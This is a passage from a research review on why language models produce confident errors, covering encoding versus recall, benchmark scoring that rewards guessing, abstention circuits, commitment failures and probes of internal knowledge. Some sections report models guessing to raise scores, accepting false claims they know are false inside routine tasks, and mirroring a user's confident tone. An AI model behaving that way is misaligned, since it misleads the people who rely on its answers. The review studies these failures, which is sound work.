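GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% and 98% of the facts, so very few of their errors come from facts they never encoded. Without thinking, they failed to recall 34% and 26% of all facts despite having encoded them, and with thinking they still failed on 12% and 11%. Increasing model size alone does not fix these recall failures. From the smallest Gemma model to the largest, the share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85% to 23%, but the share that were encoded but never known rose from 13% to 32%.

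The gap between encoding and knowing comes partly from the definitions, since a model counts as encoding a fact after one success out of two but as knowing it only after four out of four. Without thinking, GPT-5 answered all four questions correctly for only about 65% of the facts it had encoded, but it answered both wordings of the direct question correctly for 83%. Counting only the direct question would lower its failure rate on encoded facts from about 35% to 17%, which is still a lot of stored facts that a plain question does not elicit.

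The encoding test also gives the model far more context than a bare question does. The paragraph before the missing name is typically about 100 words long, and in this example it names the other three musicians. This context could help the model recall "Bobby Paterson", or it could make the model less likely to name another bassist it would otherwise have chosen. Success with the paragraph and failure without it therefore fit both the recall view and the suppression view.

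### Rare facts and reversed questions

Researchers have long known that language models do badly on obscure facts, and have usually assumed the models never learned them. To check this, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least and most visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones without thinking and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of about 21 points. The other leading models showed the same pattern.

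This is strong evidence that the models had learned most of the rare facts, but weaker evidence about why they got them wrong, because a rarely practised answer should also lose more often to a well-practised one.

Reversed questions were harder too. Other researchers had found that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer "What is B?", a problem called the *reversal curse*. GPT-5 without thinking recalled 83% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, and 12 of the 13 models did worse in reverse. The disadvantage disappeared in multiple choice, where nine models did better on the reversed questions than on the direct ones and the other four did about equally well on both. The models could evidently recognise the reversed link even when they could not produce the answer.

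However, multiple choice both supplies the right answer, which should help if recall had failed, and limits the wrong answers to three. Those three were plausible, but the researchers did not choose them to match each model's mistakes. If the options left out the band a model habitually gave, multiple choice also removed the dominant response.

The wording of the question made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical comparisons. Kim and colleagues found that rewording often corrects an error, but both results could hold because the comparisons measure overall success. A new wording could correct some answers and spoil about as many others, leaving overall success about the same.

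### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall without thinking, and only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Thinking helped most where recall had been weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which left a gap of only 2 points between them.

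Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make answers more varied, so one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, for example by reasoning that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. Or it might help the model retrieve the fact itself.

More varied guesses should, by luck, increase the number of questions with at least one right answer, but not the number that the model answers correctly nearly every time. Both numbers rose in the models trained to think, so variety cannot be the main explanation there. In the three larger Gemma models, which reasoned step by step only because a prompt told them to, the first number rose and the second fell, so thinking seems mostly to have given them extra guesses.

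Inference is harder to rule out. Calderon and colleagues prefer retrieval as the explanation because the facts require no chain of reasoning and because the benefit depends so heavily on encoding. But they accept that a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) also finds that thinking aids retrieval, partly because related facts appear in the text. Still, better retrieval need not mean that the right answer was absent before, since extra support could equally help an answer that was already active but losing to a wrong one.

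The study cannot settle this because the grader recorded only whether an answer was right, wrong, partly right or impossible to judge. Calderon and colleagues do not report which wrong answers the models gave or how confident they were in them. A model that names the same wrong band eight times, perhaps a famous one, gets the same score as a model that names eight different wrong bands. The repeated band would be a confident error and might well be a dominant response, while the eight different bands would look more like guesses made for lack of an answer.

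### How to tell failed recall from failed suppression

The most direct evidence would be how much support the right answer has when the model gives the wrong one. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that right answers often appear among the high-probability candidates even though the model does not choose them. In those cases, the model did recall the right answer, at least to some degree.

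Evidence that a model recognises an answer is less useful for settling whether the model recalled it. In *Inside-Out* (2025), researchers trained a simple classifier to judge answers from a model's internal activity. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced the right answer once in 1,000 attempts. This is strong evidence that the model had stored the answer, but the classifier judged each question together with a candidate answer, which may have activated knowledge that the question alone did not.

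Interventions can also distinguish between the two views. Weakening the wrong answer should bring out the right one only if suppression has failed. A hint towards the right answer could help in either case, but if recall has failed, it should work much better than an equally strong push against the wrong answer.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, wrote the first token of the right answer into the model's reply and let the model continue. Their main results use only answers of two or more tokens, so that the hint never gave away the whole answer. On three sets of English questions, this hint corrected 40% to 50% of errors in 13 of 16 open models, and 22% to 33% in the three weakest. A random token in the same place lowered accuracy by about 23 points on average, so the benefit did not come from just starting the reply.

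The results suggest that the errors are a mixture of competition and failed recall. In 43% of the errors made by Llama 3.1 8B, a token that begins the right answer was among the most likely first tokens, meaning those that together made up 95% of the probability. The hint corrected 54% of these errors, which could be cases of competition, and 40% of the rest, where a failure of recall is more plausible.

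A hint may help a model guess. If the answer is a city that hosted the Olympics and begins with "P", Paris is a good guess even for someone who doesn't know. Sok and colleagues therefore took questions where the right beginning was not among the likely candidates and compared it with a wrong beginning of the same type and similar initial probability, such as "L" for London. Four models continued more confidently from the right beginning in 60% to 67% of cases, against 50% by chance. The models seem to recognise some right beginnings that they would not have produced, although the effect is modest.

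Even this experiment does not isolate recall, because giving the model the first token of the right answer as a hint both makes that answer more likely and prevents the model from starting the wrong one. A cleaner test would block only the first token of the wrong answer, let the model choose again, and compare how many errors this corrects with how many the hint corrects.

### When a wrong word blocks the right one

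Sok and colleagues took their method from research on the *tip-of-the-tongue state*, in which a person feels sure of knowing a word but cannot produce it. Another word often comes to mind instead, as when someone searching for "obsidian" can think only of "oblong". Psychologists disagree about whether the wrong word is *blocking* the right one or is a by-product, which people notice only because the right word is too weakly active to come out. A recent review, *The Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon*, describes the blocking account as one in which cognitive control has to inhibit the wrong word before the right one can come out.

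In 1989 Gregory Jones reported evidence for blocking. He read people definitions of rare words, such as "medieval forerunner of chemistry" for "alchemy", together with a cue word. When the cue sounded like the answer, as "axial" does, people reported more tip-of-the-tongue states. But he did not report how often they found the right word, and he used different definitions for each type of cue.

Meyer and Bock (1992), in *The tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon*, corrected both problems and got the opposite result. Their 411 students found the right word 1,013 times after a similar-sounding cue and 917 times after an unrelated one. In a second experiment, 348 students received a cue only after failing to find the word without one. They then found 108 words after a similar-sounding cue and 28 after an unrelated one. When Meyer and Bock reused Jones's pairing of definitions and cue types, the apparent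 blocking returned. They traced it to a few unusually difficult definitions that he had paired with similar-sounding words.

This is good evidence that hearing a similar word usually helps, but weaker evidence about wrong words that come from a person's own memory. In *Phonological Interlopers Tend to Repeat When Tip-of-the-Tongue States Repeat* (Oliver and Humphreys, 2019), 40 students thought aloud about the same definitions twice, a week apart. When a tip-of-the-tongue state recurred for the same word, information from the first attempt came back in 26% of cases, compared with 13% when students twice said they didn't know the word. Repeated fragments and words related by sound were especially common in the tip-of-the-tongue states.

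Oliver and Humphreys suggest that memory settles into a particular wrong pattern, and that each failed attempt strengthens it. This fits earlier experiments by Humphreys and others, in which people who had longer to search for a word were more likely to get stuck on it again. If so, a failure of recall can create a competitor that makes the next failure more likely.

Competition can also be why the right answer was never recalled. *On the reliability of retrieval-induced forgetting* describes interference theory, which holds that a stored memory may be inaccessible because other memories are strongly tied to the same cue. Someone trying to remember a friend's new address may keep recalling the old one. Hints can make recall even harder. *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* (Lehmer and Bäuml, 2018) reviews many experiments in which people studied a list and later saw some of its items as reminders,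 which often made it harder to recall the rest.

A language model could fail in the same way. The association between "trench" and "Pacific" might keep its early layers from retrieving the stored answer, "Indian Ocean." At the last layer, the error would look like a recall failure, and lowering the logit of "Pacific" would only produce another wrong ocean. Weakening "Pacific" in the earlier layers might still let the model retrieve the right one. An experiment that suppresses "Pacific" only at the output could therefore miss competition that occurred in earlier layers.

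## The view that models are trained to answer and commit

The suppression and recall views try to explain why a model gave one answer and not another. A third view concerns the earlier choice between answering and declining to answer. In this view, the dominant response is to answer, or to go along with a request, when the model should admit that it does not know or object to the question. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of unanswerable questions, counts both admitting ignorance and objecting as *abstention*, and even reasoning models do badly on it.

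Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since he was born in autumn. The model answered every time, but no single date was dominant, and none is a confident error in the sense of a wrong answer that the model keeps repeating.

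### Why learning from text produces errors

The first half of Kalai and colleagues' argument is that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would lead the model to make some false statements even if the text contained none. A model can learn the patterns of spelling, but nothing about a person's name predicts their birthday.

To make this precise, they compare producing a true statement with recognising one. Call the set of plausible true statements V and the set of plausible false ones E. In an imaginary test, half the items are true statements drawn from real text and half are false statements drawn at random. A language model can take this test if we count it as accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. Then

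err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates a false statement, and err_test is the share of the test it gets wrong. The term δ measures poor calibration as the difference between the probability the model puts on the statements it accepts and how often they appear in real text.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing the two kinds of mistake. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but a model that accepts one must also generate it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. Rejecting true statements doesn't prevent generation errors either. A well-calibrated model still puts about the right total probability on the statements it rejects, and when true statements are few, most of that probability goes to false ones. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has 364 wrong dates.

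For facts that follow no pattern, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning follows Alan Turing's method of using the share of observations seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

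This does not make errors inevitable. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would predict text badly and have a large δ. Later training can teach a model to abstain, though the model becomes less well calibrated, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) states that models can abstain when uncertain.

The bound also applies mainly to facts a model never learned, and such facts accounted for few of the leading models' errors in Calderon and colleagues' tests.

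### What a guess is worth

The second half of the argument is that later training has not removed the guessing because developers compare versions of a model by their test scores. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. If tests instead deducted one point for each wrong answer, guessing would earn 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, and abstaining would be better.

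A guess with probability *p* of being right and penalty *L* for being wrong earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Lose 1 point | Lose 3 points | Lose 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
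| Guess only if more than | 0% sure | 50% sure | 75% sure | 90% sure |

When wrong answers aren't penalized, guessing always improves a model's expected score. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing false statements.

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show that which model ranks higher can depend on how errors are scored. The older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would average −0.51 points per question and gpt-5-thinking-mini would average −0.04.

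Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran a similar comparison and then changed the instructions. At first, GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions, got 16% right and got 21% wrong. Telling it to guess, and that only correct answers earned credit, was enough to cut the share it declined to 1.5%. Right answers rose to 22%, but wrong answers rose to 77%. If its other answers stayed the same, it got only about one in ten of the newly answered questions right, so most of its abstentions had been sensible.

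The same paper reports a test of a simple safeguard, in which each of four leading models answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Errors fell in every model, but accuracy fell too. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy dropped from 71% to 61%. A developer who chose between versions by accuracy alone would reject the safeguard.

These experiments show that common tests reward guessing, but showing that this reward caused the habit would require training the same model under different scoring rules. The scoring described in the prompt does not fully explain the guessing either. When the instructions described scoring equivalent to losing three or nine points per error, the four models abstained more often but still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question. Perhaps training had made answering a habit that the instructions only partly overcame, which would be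 a failure of control. Alternatively, the models may have overestimated their chances of being right and correctly applied the scoring rule to those estimates.

### A refusal that familiarity switches off

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, answers a question. They separated the model's activity into *features*, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and followed how these strengthen or inhibit one another.

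Without the chat format, Haiku continued the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". This was a guess, because it had no information about Batkin. When a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him. In chats, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, and together they outweigh the features that promote naming a sport. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

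The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport. When they inhibited those features in the question about Jordan, its replies sometimes suggested uncertainty.

They then looked at a mistake the model made without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had weakly activated some of the known-answer features, which suppressed the refusal. When the researchers inhibited these features enough, the model declined to answer. It had declined without intervention when asked about a less famous researcher.

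This mechanism reverses the suppression view. The model declines by default, and errors occur when familiarity wrongly inhibits that default, so more inhibition of the same kind would make the problem worse. Both accounts can still describe the same model, since pretraining makes a plausible guess the default and later training adds a refusal that normally overrides it.

The evidence comes from a handful of prompts and one natural error, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity. Even then, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. If Haiku could have named one of Karpathy's papers in reply to a different question, its error about him was a failure of recall that did not trigger a refusal, rather than a lack of knowledge.

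In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar signals in smaller open models. They classified basketball players, films, cities and songs as known if the model got at least two facts about them right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. In Gemma 2, one direction in the residual stream was active almost only for known names and another almost only for unknown ones. The misspelling "Michael Joordan" and an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine", both activated the second direction.

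Steering the 2-billion-parameter chat model towards "unknown" made it refuse nearly every question about unfamiliar names, and in one example even a question about LeBron James. Steering towards "known" reduced refusals only slightly, though it led the model to invent a birth date for a made-up player. The effects were weaker in two larger models. Ferrando and colleagues found these directions with tools trained on the version of Gemma without chat training, so chat training seems to have reused an existing signal to control when the model refuses.

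The "unknown" signal also weakened the attention of the heads that normally retrieve facts about a name. If such a signal wrongly marked a name as unfamiliar, it could therefore cause a recall failure as well as a refusal. Because the signal concerns only the name, it can correctly treat Karpathy as familiar and still be a poor guide to whether the model knows his papers.

### When abstention comes too late

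In a newer study, *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead describe models as starting towards an answer and failing to stop. They tested ten open models on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information. For each question, they took the highest logit of any token that could begin an answer and subtracted the highest logit of any token that could begin a refusal. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of this margin matched whether the model went on to answer or refuse.

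On average, the margin favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B. But given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues then attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and feed-forward layer, and learned which gates mattered for telling the two kinds of question apart, typically about 5% of them. The parts that favoured answering were mostly in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstention came later and often failed to reverse the lead that answering already had. The researchers call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

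That conclusion needs more support. The margin separates the questions on average, but this does not show that the model had detected the problem in the 27% of cases where the margin favoured answering. A small classifier trained on the activity of the selected parts was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin, so some useful information is lost before the output. But if the abstention signals were merely too weak, amplifying them should help, yet multiplying them by as much as 1,000 left the number of unsupported answers largely unchanged.

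The questions may partly explain the difference from Haiku. A model can detect an unfamiliar name early, but it has to understand both the question and the document to notice that the answer is missing. A web forum post about an informal experiment on Llama 2 13B also describes a "tug of war" between confidence and doubt. The model matched the user's tone 97.5% of the time when the user sounded certain, but only 57.5% of the time when the user sounded unsure. This is weak evidence because the experiment was small and measured tone, not whether the model gave a false answer.

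### False claims inside routine tasks

Models sometimes fail to correct a false claim even when they demonstrably know it is false. For *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 requests that each contained a false claim. One asked for the main features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008". DeepSeek-V3.2 pointed out that the car reached customers in 2012. But when the same request was part of a literature review, with instructions to use formal prose and stick to the outline, the model stated as fact that the car debuted in 2008.

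Inside a task, all eight models let pass some of the claims they corrected in isolation, from 19.3% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 89.6% for GPT-5.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 let 31.0% pass.

These figures better reflect whether a model can fail than how often it does. Chen and colleagues tried up to ten versions of the task for each claim and counted a failure if the model fully accepted the claim in any of them. In a separate test that combined all the elements of a task, six models accepted between 4% and 60% of claims without reservation, with GPT-5.1 at 30%. With the bare requests, no model accepted more than 5%.

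Background such as "I'm a grad student" added only 0.4 percentage points on average. A length limit added 8.9 points, and a mild instruction to leave out extra commentary added 10.1. Lack of space doesn't fully explain this, at least for Gemini 3 Flash, which accepted 39.5% of the claims with a 3,000-word limit and 14.7% with no limit. Stronger instructions had a much larger effect. GPT-5.1 accepted 10% of the claims when the user only set a length, and 90% when the user also demanded plain fact without caveats. A user who demands that has practically asked the model not to object, so the model may be following instructions rather than making an error when it stays silent.

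Chen and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-9B's internal activity on 134 pairs of prompts in which the model corrected a false claim in isolation but accepted it in a task. At the tokens of the claim, the activity was nearly identical in both prompts, with a similarity above 0.99 in every layer. Surprisal, a measure of how improbable the model rated the claim's words, also matched closely, with a correlation of 0.96. At the last token of the prompt, the activity differed clearly in the middle layers. When the claim was part of a task, attention to it was about 40% lower in the early layers, then more than twice as high in later layers, after the difference had emerged. The researchers conclude that the model registers the error but does not act on it.

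The evidence that the model "registers the error" is weaker than it looks. Near-identical activity shows that the model processed the claim the same way both times, but not that it marked the claim as false. The same sentences with true dates would have been a better comparison. Some of the similarity is also guaranteed because these models process text from left to right, so instructions that follow a claim cannot change how the model processed it.

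There is better evidence that the outcome depends on the middle layers. Steering those layers along a direction computed from the difference between the paired prompts restored 50% of the corrections, compared with 10% for a random direction. This shows that the model could still correct the claim during a task. But because the direction points from the task prompt towards the isolated one, steering may work by weakening the instructions' influence rather than by strengthening a signal that the claim is false.

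### A habit without a right answer behind it

These failures to correct come closest to the suppression view, because the model has the right answer but a habit of doing as asked overrides it. Unlike the instruction in the Stroop task, which opposes the habit, the instruction to write the review without commentary supports it, and only the model's knowledge opposes it. Control in the two-pathway network works by strengthening the influence of the current task, which here could make the model even less likely to object.

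In the birthday example, the model may have no right answer for suppression to uncover. Suppressing 3 July would only lead to another date, so the model has to suppress every date or boost "I don't know". A successful repair would replace a wrong answer with an honest refusal. Accuracy would stay the same, so steering or blocking experiments that count only right answers would record the repair as a failure.

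The incentive argument explains why a model answers but not why it gives a particular wrong answer. In the altered riddle, an incentive to answer would favor "father" as much as "mother". Every scoring rule in the table also gives a full point for a right answer, so a model that can produce "Indian Ocean" would not score higher by answering "Pacific". Something other than the incentive must make "Pacific" the leading answer, though training may then make the model more committed to it. GPT-4's probabilities, for example, were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

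## Whether the right answer is active when the wrong one comes out

The suppression view implies that "Indian Ocean" had some support when Mistral-7B answered "Pacific Ocean", while the recall view implies that it had almost none. Training that rewards commitment could produce the error in either case. It makes sense to check the output probabilities, because the right answer may have a good share of the probability even when the model gives a different one. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) measured that share in 18 open models in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*.

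### Counting every name of the right answer

The models came from the Qwen and Llama families, had between 0.8 and 72 billion parameters, and each answered 3,000 short factual questions. Because an answer can have several names, Yeom and colleagues took every name that the question sets accept, varied the capital letters and spacing, and noted the first token of each version. This usually gave 12 to 20 tokens per question. They then added up the probabilities of these tokens at the point where the model begins its answer:

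P(right) = Σ P(v | question), over every token v that begins an accepted name

They call a wrong answer a *commitment failure* if this sum is at least 0.2. They also use the sum as their only test of whether the model knows the answer, whereas Simhi and colleagues required six right answers out of six.

In the main example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. As the first token, "Saint" had a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115, and rarer forms of the right answer brought the total to 0.501. A rival token, "Mos", apparently the start of "Moscow", had 0.312. The model always takes the single most probable token, so it began with "Mos" even though the tokens for the right answer had a higher combined probability.

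Among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, commitment failures made up 16% of errors in the smallest model of each family, 41% in the largest Qwen model and 47% in the largest Llama model. Their number grew too, from 401 of 2,559 errors in the smallest Llama model to 780 of only 1,659 in the largest. Commitment failures still rose with size when Yeom and colleagues moved the threshold to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.4.

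### What a first token can show

About 80% of these cases are weaker evidence than the cathedral example, because the first token fit the right answer and the reply went wrong later. For example, the right answer might be Adam Smith, and the model writes "Adam Levine". If the model was going to write "Adam Levine" from the start, the high probability of "Adam" had nothing to do with Adam Smith, but the sum still includes it as support for Smith.

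| Instruction-tuned model | Errors | Rival wins at the first token | First token fits, reply diverges later | Right answer below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 2.9% | 13.5% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 6.0% | 34.7% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 3.3% | 12.4% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 8.8% | 23.7% | 67.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 10.2% | 36.8% | 53.0% |

In an appendix, Yeom and colleagues accept that their measure cannot distinguish belief in the right answer from a first word that several names share, such as "Sir" or "Saint". The direct test would measure the probability of "Smith" once the model has written "Adam", but they measured only how uncertain the model was about its second token. When that token did not fit any accepted name, as with "Levine", this uncertainty, measured as average entropy, was 3.19 in the smallest Qwen model and 0.43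 in the largest. The largest model was therefore usually fairly sure of the wrong token, which left little probability for a right one such as "Smith".

Some of these replies may be right. Yeom and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if it matched none of the accepted names, so a correct answer in an unlisted form would be counted as wrong and could still begin with a fitting token. In the two largest tuned models, 77% and 83% of the replies that diverged later matched an accepted name for at least two tokens. One of their examples of a real error is "George Washington Carver" for "George Washington", but that reply contains the right name and would normally pass a matching test.

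A further experiment with full-sentence answers doesn't settle the question, because the paper gives two incompatible accounts of it. The main text reports that the right answer had an average support of 0.77 when Qwen3.5 9B was about to give a wrong one, but an appendix reports support near zero throughout.

### When a rival wins at the first token

The stricter cases, in which the model's first token fits no accepted name, are 2.9% to 10.2% of errors in the tuned models. They fit the suppression view much better, since the model chooses a stronger competitor over a right answer with substantial support. A shared beginning can still overstate that support, because "Saint" might have led to another cathedral.

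In large tuned models, the right answer rarely loses only because its support is split between spellings, as seems to happen in the Saint Basil example. Such an error would not require a dominant wrong answer. In their appendices, Yeom and colleagues grouped the spellings of each answer and chose the most probable group, which corrected only 2.4% of the strict cases in the largest Llama model and 1.8% in the largest Qwen model. In the typical strict case, the rival token was 1.45 times as probable as all the names of the right answer combined in that Llama model, and 1.65 times as probable in that Qwen model. The ratio in the Saint Basil example is only 0.62, which is unusual even for the smallest tuned models, where the median was 1.13.

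This also weakens the paper's claim that failures differ from correct answers mainly in how the support is spread. For Qwen3.5 9B, the best single token of the right answer averaged 0.26 in the strict cases and 0.78 when the model answered correctly. Total support for the right answer was almost the same, at about 0.26 and 0.79, so support was weaker in the failures rather than more spread out. Part of the difference is true by definition, because a token that is less probable than another can't have a probability above 0.5.

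The threshold is also a problem for a theory of confident errors because it excludes the most confident ones from the strict cases. If the right answer has a probability of at least 0.2, the wrong one can have at most 0.8. Yet 0.2 is more than the suppression view requires, since a right answer with a probability of 0.05 already has far more support than an arbitrary one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of errors that could involve competition is 43% by the looser standard in Sok and colleagues' hint experiments, 33% at the 0.2 threshold and 8.8% by the strict standard.

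### How instruction tuning changes the winner

In the strict cases, the probability of the winning wrong token rises with size in tuned models, from 0.31 to 0.57 in Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama. In *base* models, which have no instruction tuning, it stays at about 0.3, with 0.26 in the smallest Llama model and 0.33 in the largest. Larger tuned models are therefore more confident in their wrong answers, as we would expect if training makes models commit to an answer.

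Tuning does not seem to create the competition, though. In the largest base models, 40% to 42% of errors were commitment failures, close to the figures for their tuned versions. The base models had more commitment failures than the tuned models at a threshold of 0.1 and fewer at 0.4 (20% against 37% in Llama). Most likely, tuning concentrates probability on a few leading answers, whether or not they are right.

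The Llama results support this better than the Qwen results. The largest Qwen model belongs to an older generation than the smaller ones, so the Qwen trend combines the effect of size with other differences between the models. Several small Qwen base models also tend to begin with a blank line, in which case the first token reveals little about the answer.

### What probes can read

Researchers often use a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, to look for competition that ended before the last layer.

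*Inside-Out*, a study of hidden knowledge, defines knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right one scores higher. On about 1,700 questions, a probe's scores showed on average 40% more knowledge than the best score based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero, but the probe ranked both Volvo answers above every wrong one.

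This looks like a strong association beating a known fact, although the researchers supplied the answers that the probe judged. The probe also recognised right answers that never appeared in 1,000 attempts, which is evidence against competition. Even an answer with a probability of 1% has only about a 0.004% chance of never appearing in that many attempts, so the models had almost no chance of producing these answers. That is closer to a failure of recall. The probe raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7% when it chose among answers the models had produced themselves. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the missing right answers to the list.

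Cases where the model sometimes produces the right answer unaided are more relevant. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 answers to each question. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the right answer, once. When a probe chose among the 30 answers, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some of the groups where the model was usually wrong or divided. Accuracy started low because these groups were defined to contain questions on which the model's usual answer fails. Still, the model had a small chance of producing the right answer, and the probe could identify it using information in the model.

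The same probes, when trained on one kind of task, rarely did better on another than a simple score based on the output logits, so they probably had not found a general signal for truth that the model could use.

### Why readable information may go unused

A probe can show that information is present without showing that it influences the answer. The final choice between two tokens depends on the last state of the residual stream, *h*, only through the margin

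m = (u_right − u_wrong) · h

where each *u* is the fixed list of weights that turns *h* into the logit for that token. A probe can use any weights that work. Suppose *h* contained just two numbers, one for the strength of an association and one that is +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one. If the output weights ignore the second number, a probe can read the truth perfectly, yet changing that number would leave the answer as it was. Information in an earlier layer can be lost in the same way if no later layer picks it up.

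*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a possible case of the right answer being active during an error. On trials where a model chose the wrong value from about 50, a probe on its final layer identified the right one 74% of the time. The paper calls this "present but not used". If that is correct, the right value never competed with the wrong one, and the error was not a failure to suppress the wrong value.

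A model can give the wrong answer even when evidence for the right one has reached its output. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, a probe scored the valid one higher 96% of the time, and the model's margin between "yes" and "no" was higher for the valid one 89% of the time. The evidence weakened "yes" for invalid conclusions, but never enough to change the answer to "no". Subtracting one fixed number from every margin raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and showing the model four solved examples had almost the same effect.

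This is a clear case of a dominant wrong response outweighing a right answer that was also active. It is also a simple case, because the bias was the same for every question and had almost disappeared in a 4-billion-parameter model. With only two possible answers, the correction could equally have come from suppressing "yes" or boosting "no".

Villuri and colleagues also tested the probe with the premises removed. It still ranked 82% of pairs correctly, so much of its success came from how plausible a conclusion sounded. When models had to write their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe. Many claims of hidden knowledge lack this comparison with visible features.

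### Right answers that later layers overturn

The logit lens is a stricter test than a probe because it uses the model's own output weights, as *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) argues. However, *PatchLens* (2026) warns that even the lens shows what is present at a layer, not what the model later uses.

Halawi and colleagues gave models up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, and made every label wrong. Accuracy in the early layers was about the same as with correct labels, then diverged at a particular depth, between layers 13 and 14 in the model GPT-J. Over 14 sets of texts, GPT-J's accuracy averaged 66% with correct labels and 37% with wrong ones. When the researchers kept the wrong labels but removed every layer after the 16th, accuracy rose to 48%, so the late layers accounted for more than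 a third of the loss. On the texts behind that difference, the right label scored highest in the middle of the network before the late layers replaced it with a wrong one.

Much of the damage came from attention heads that copy the labels of similar earlier examples. Removing five such heads narrowed the gap between wrong and correct labels by 39% on average. On a simple test task, these heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the right one's. The right answer, which the model's training favoured, does lose to a competitor here, but that competitor comes from the examples in the prompt. This differs from the altered riddle, where a trained habit overrides the prompt.

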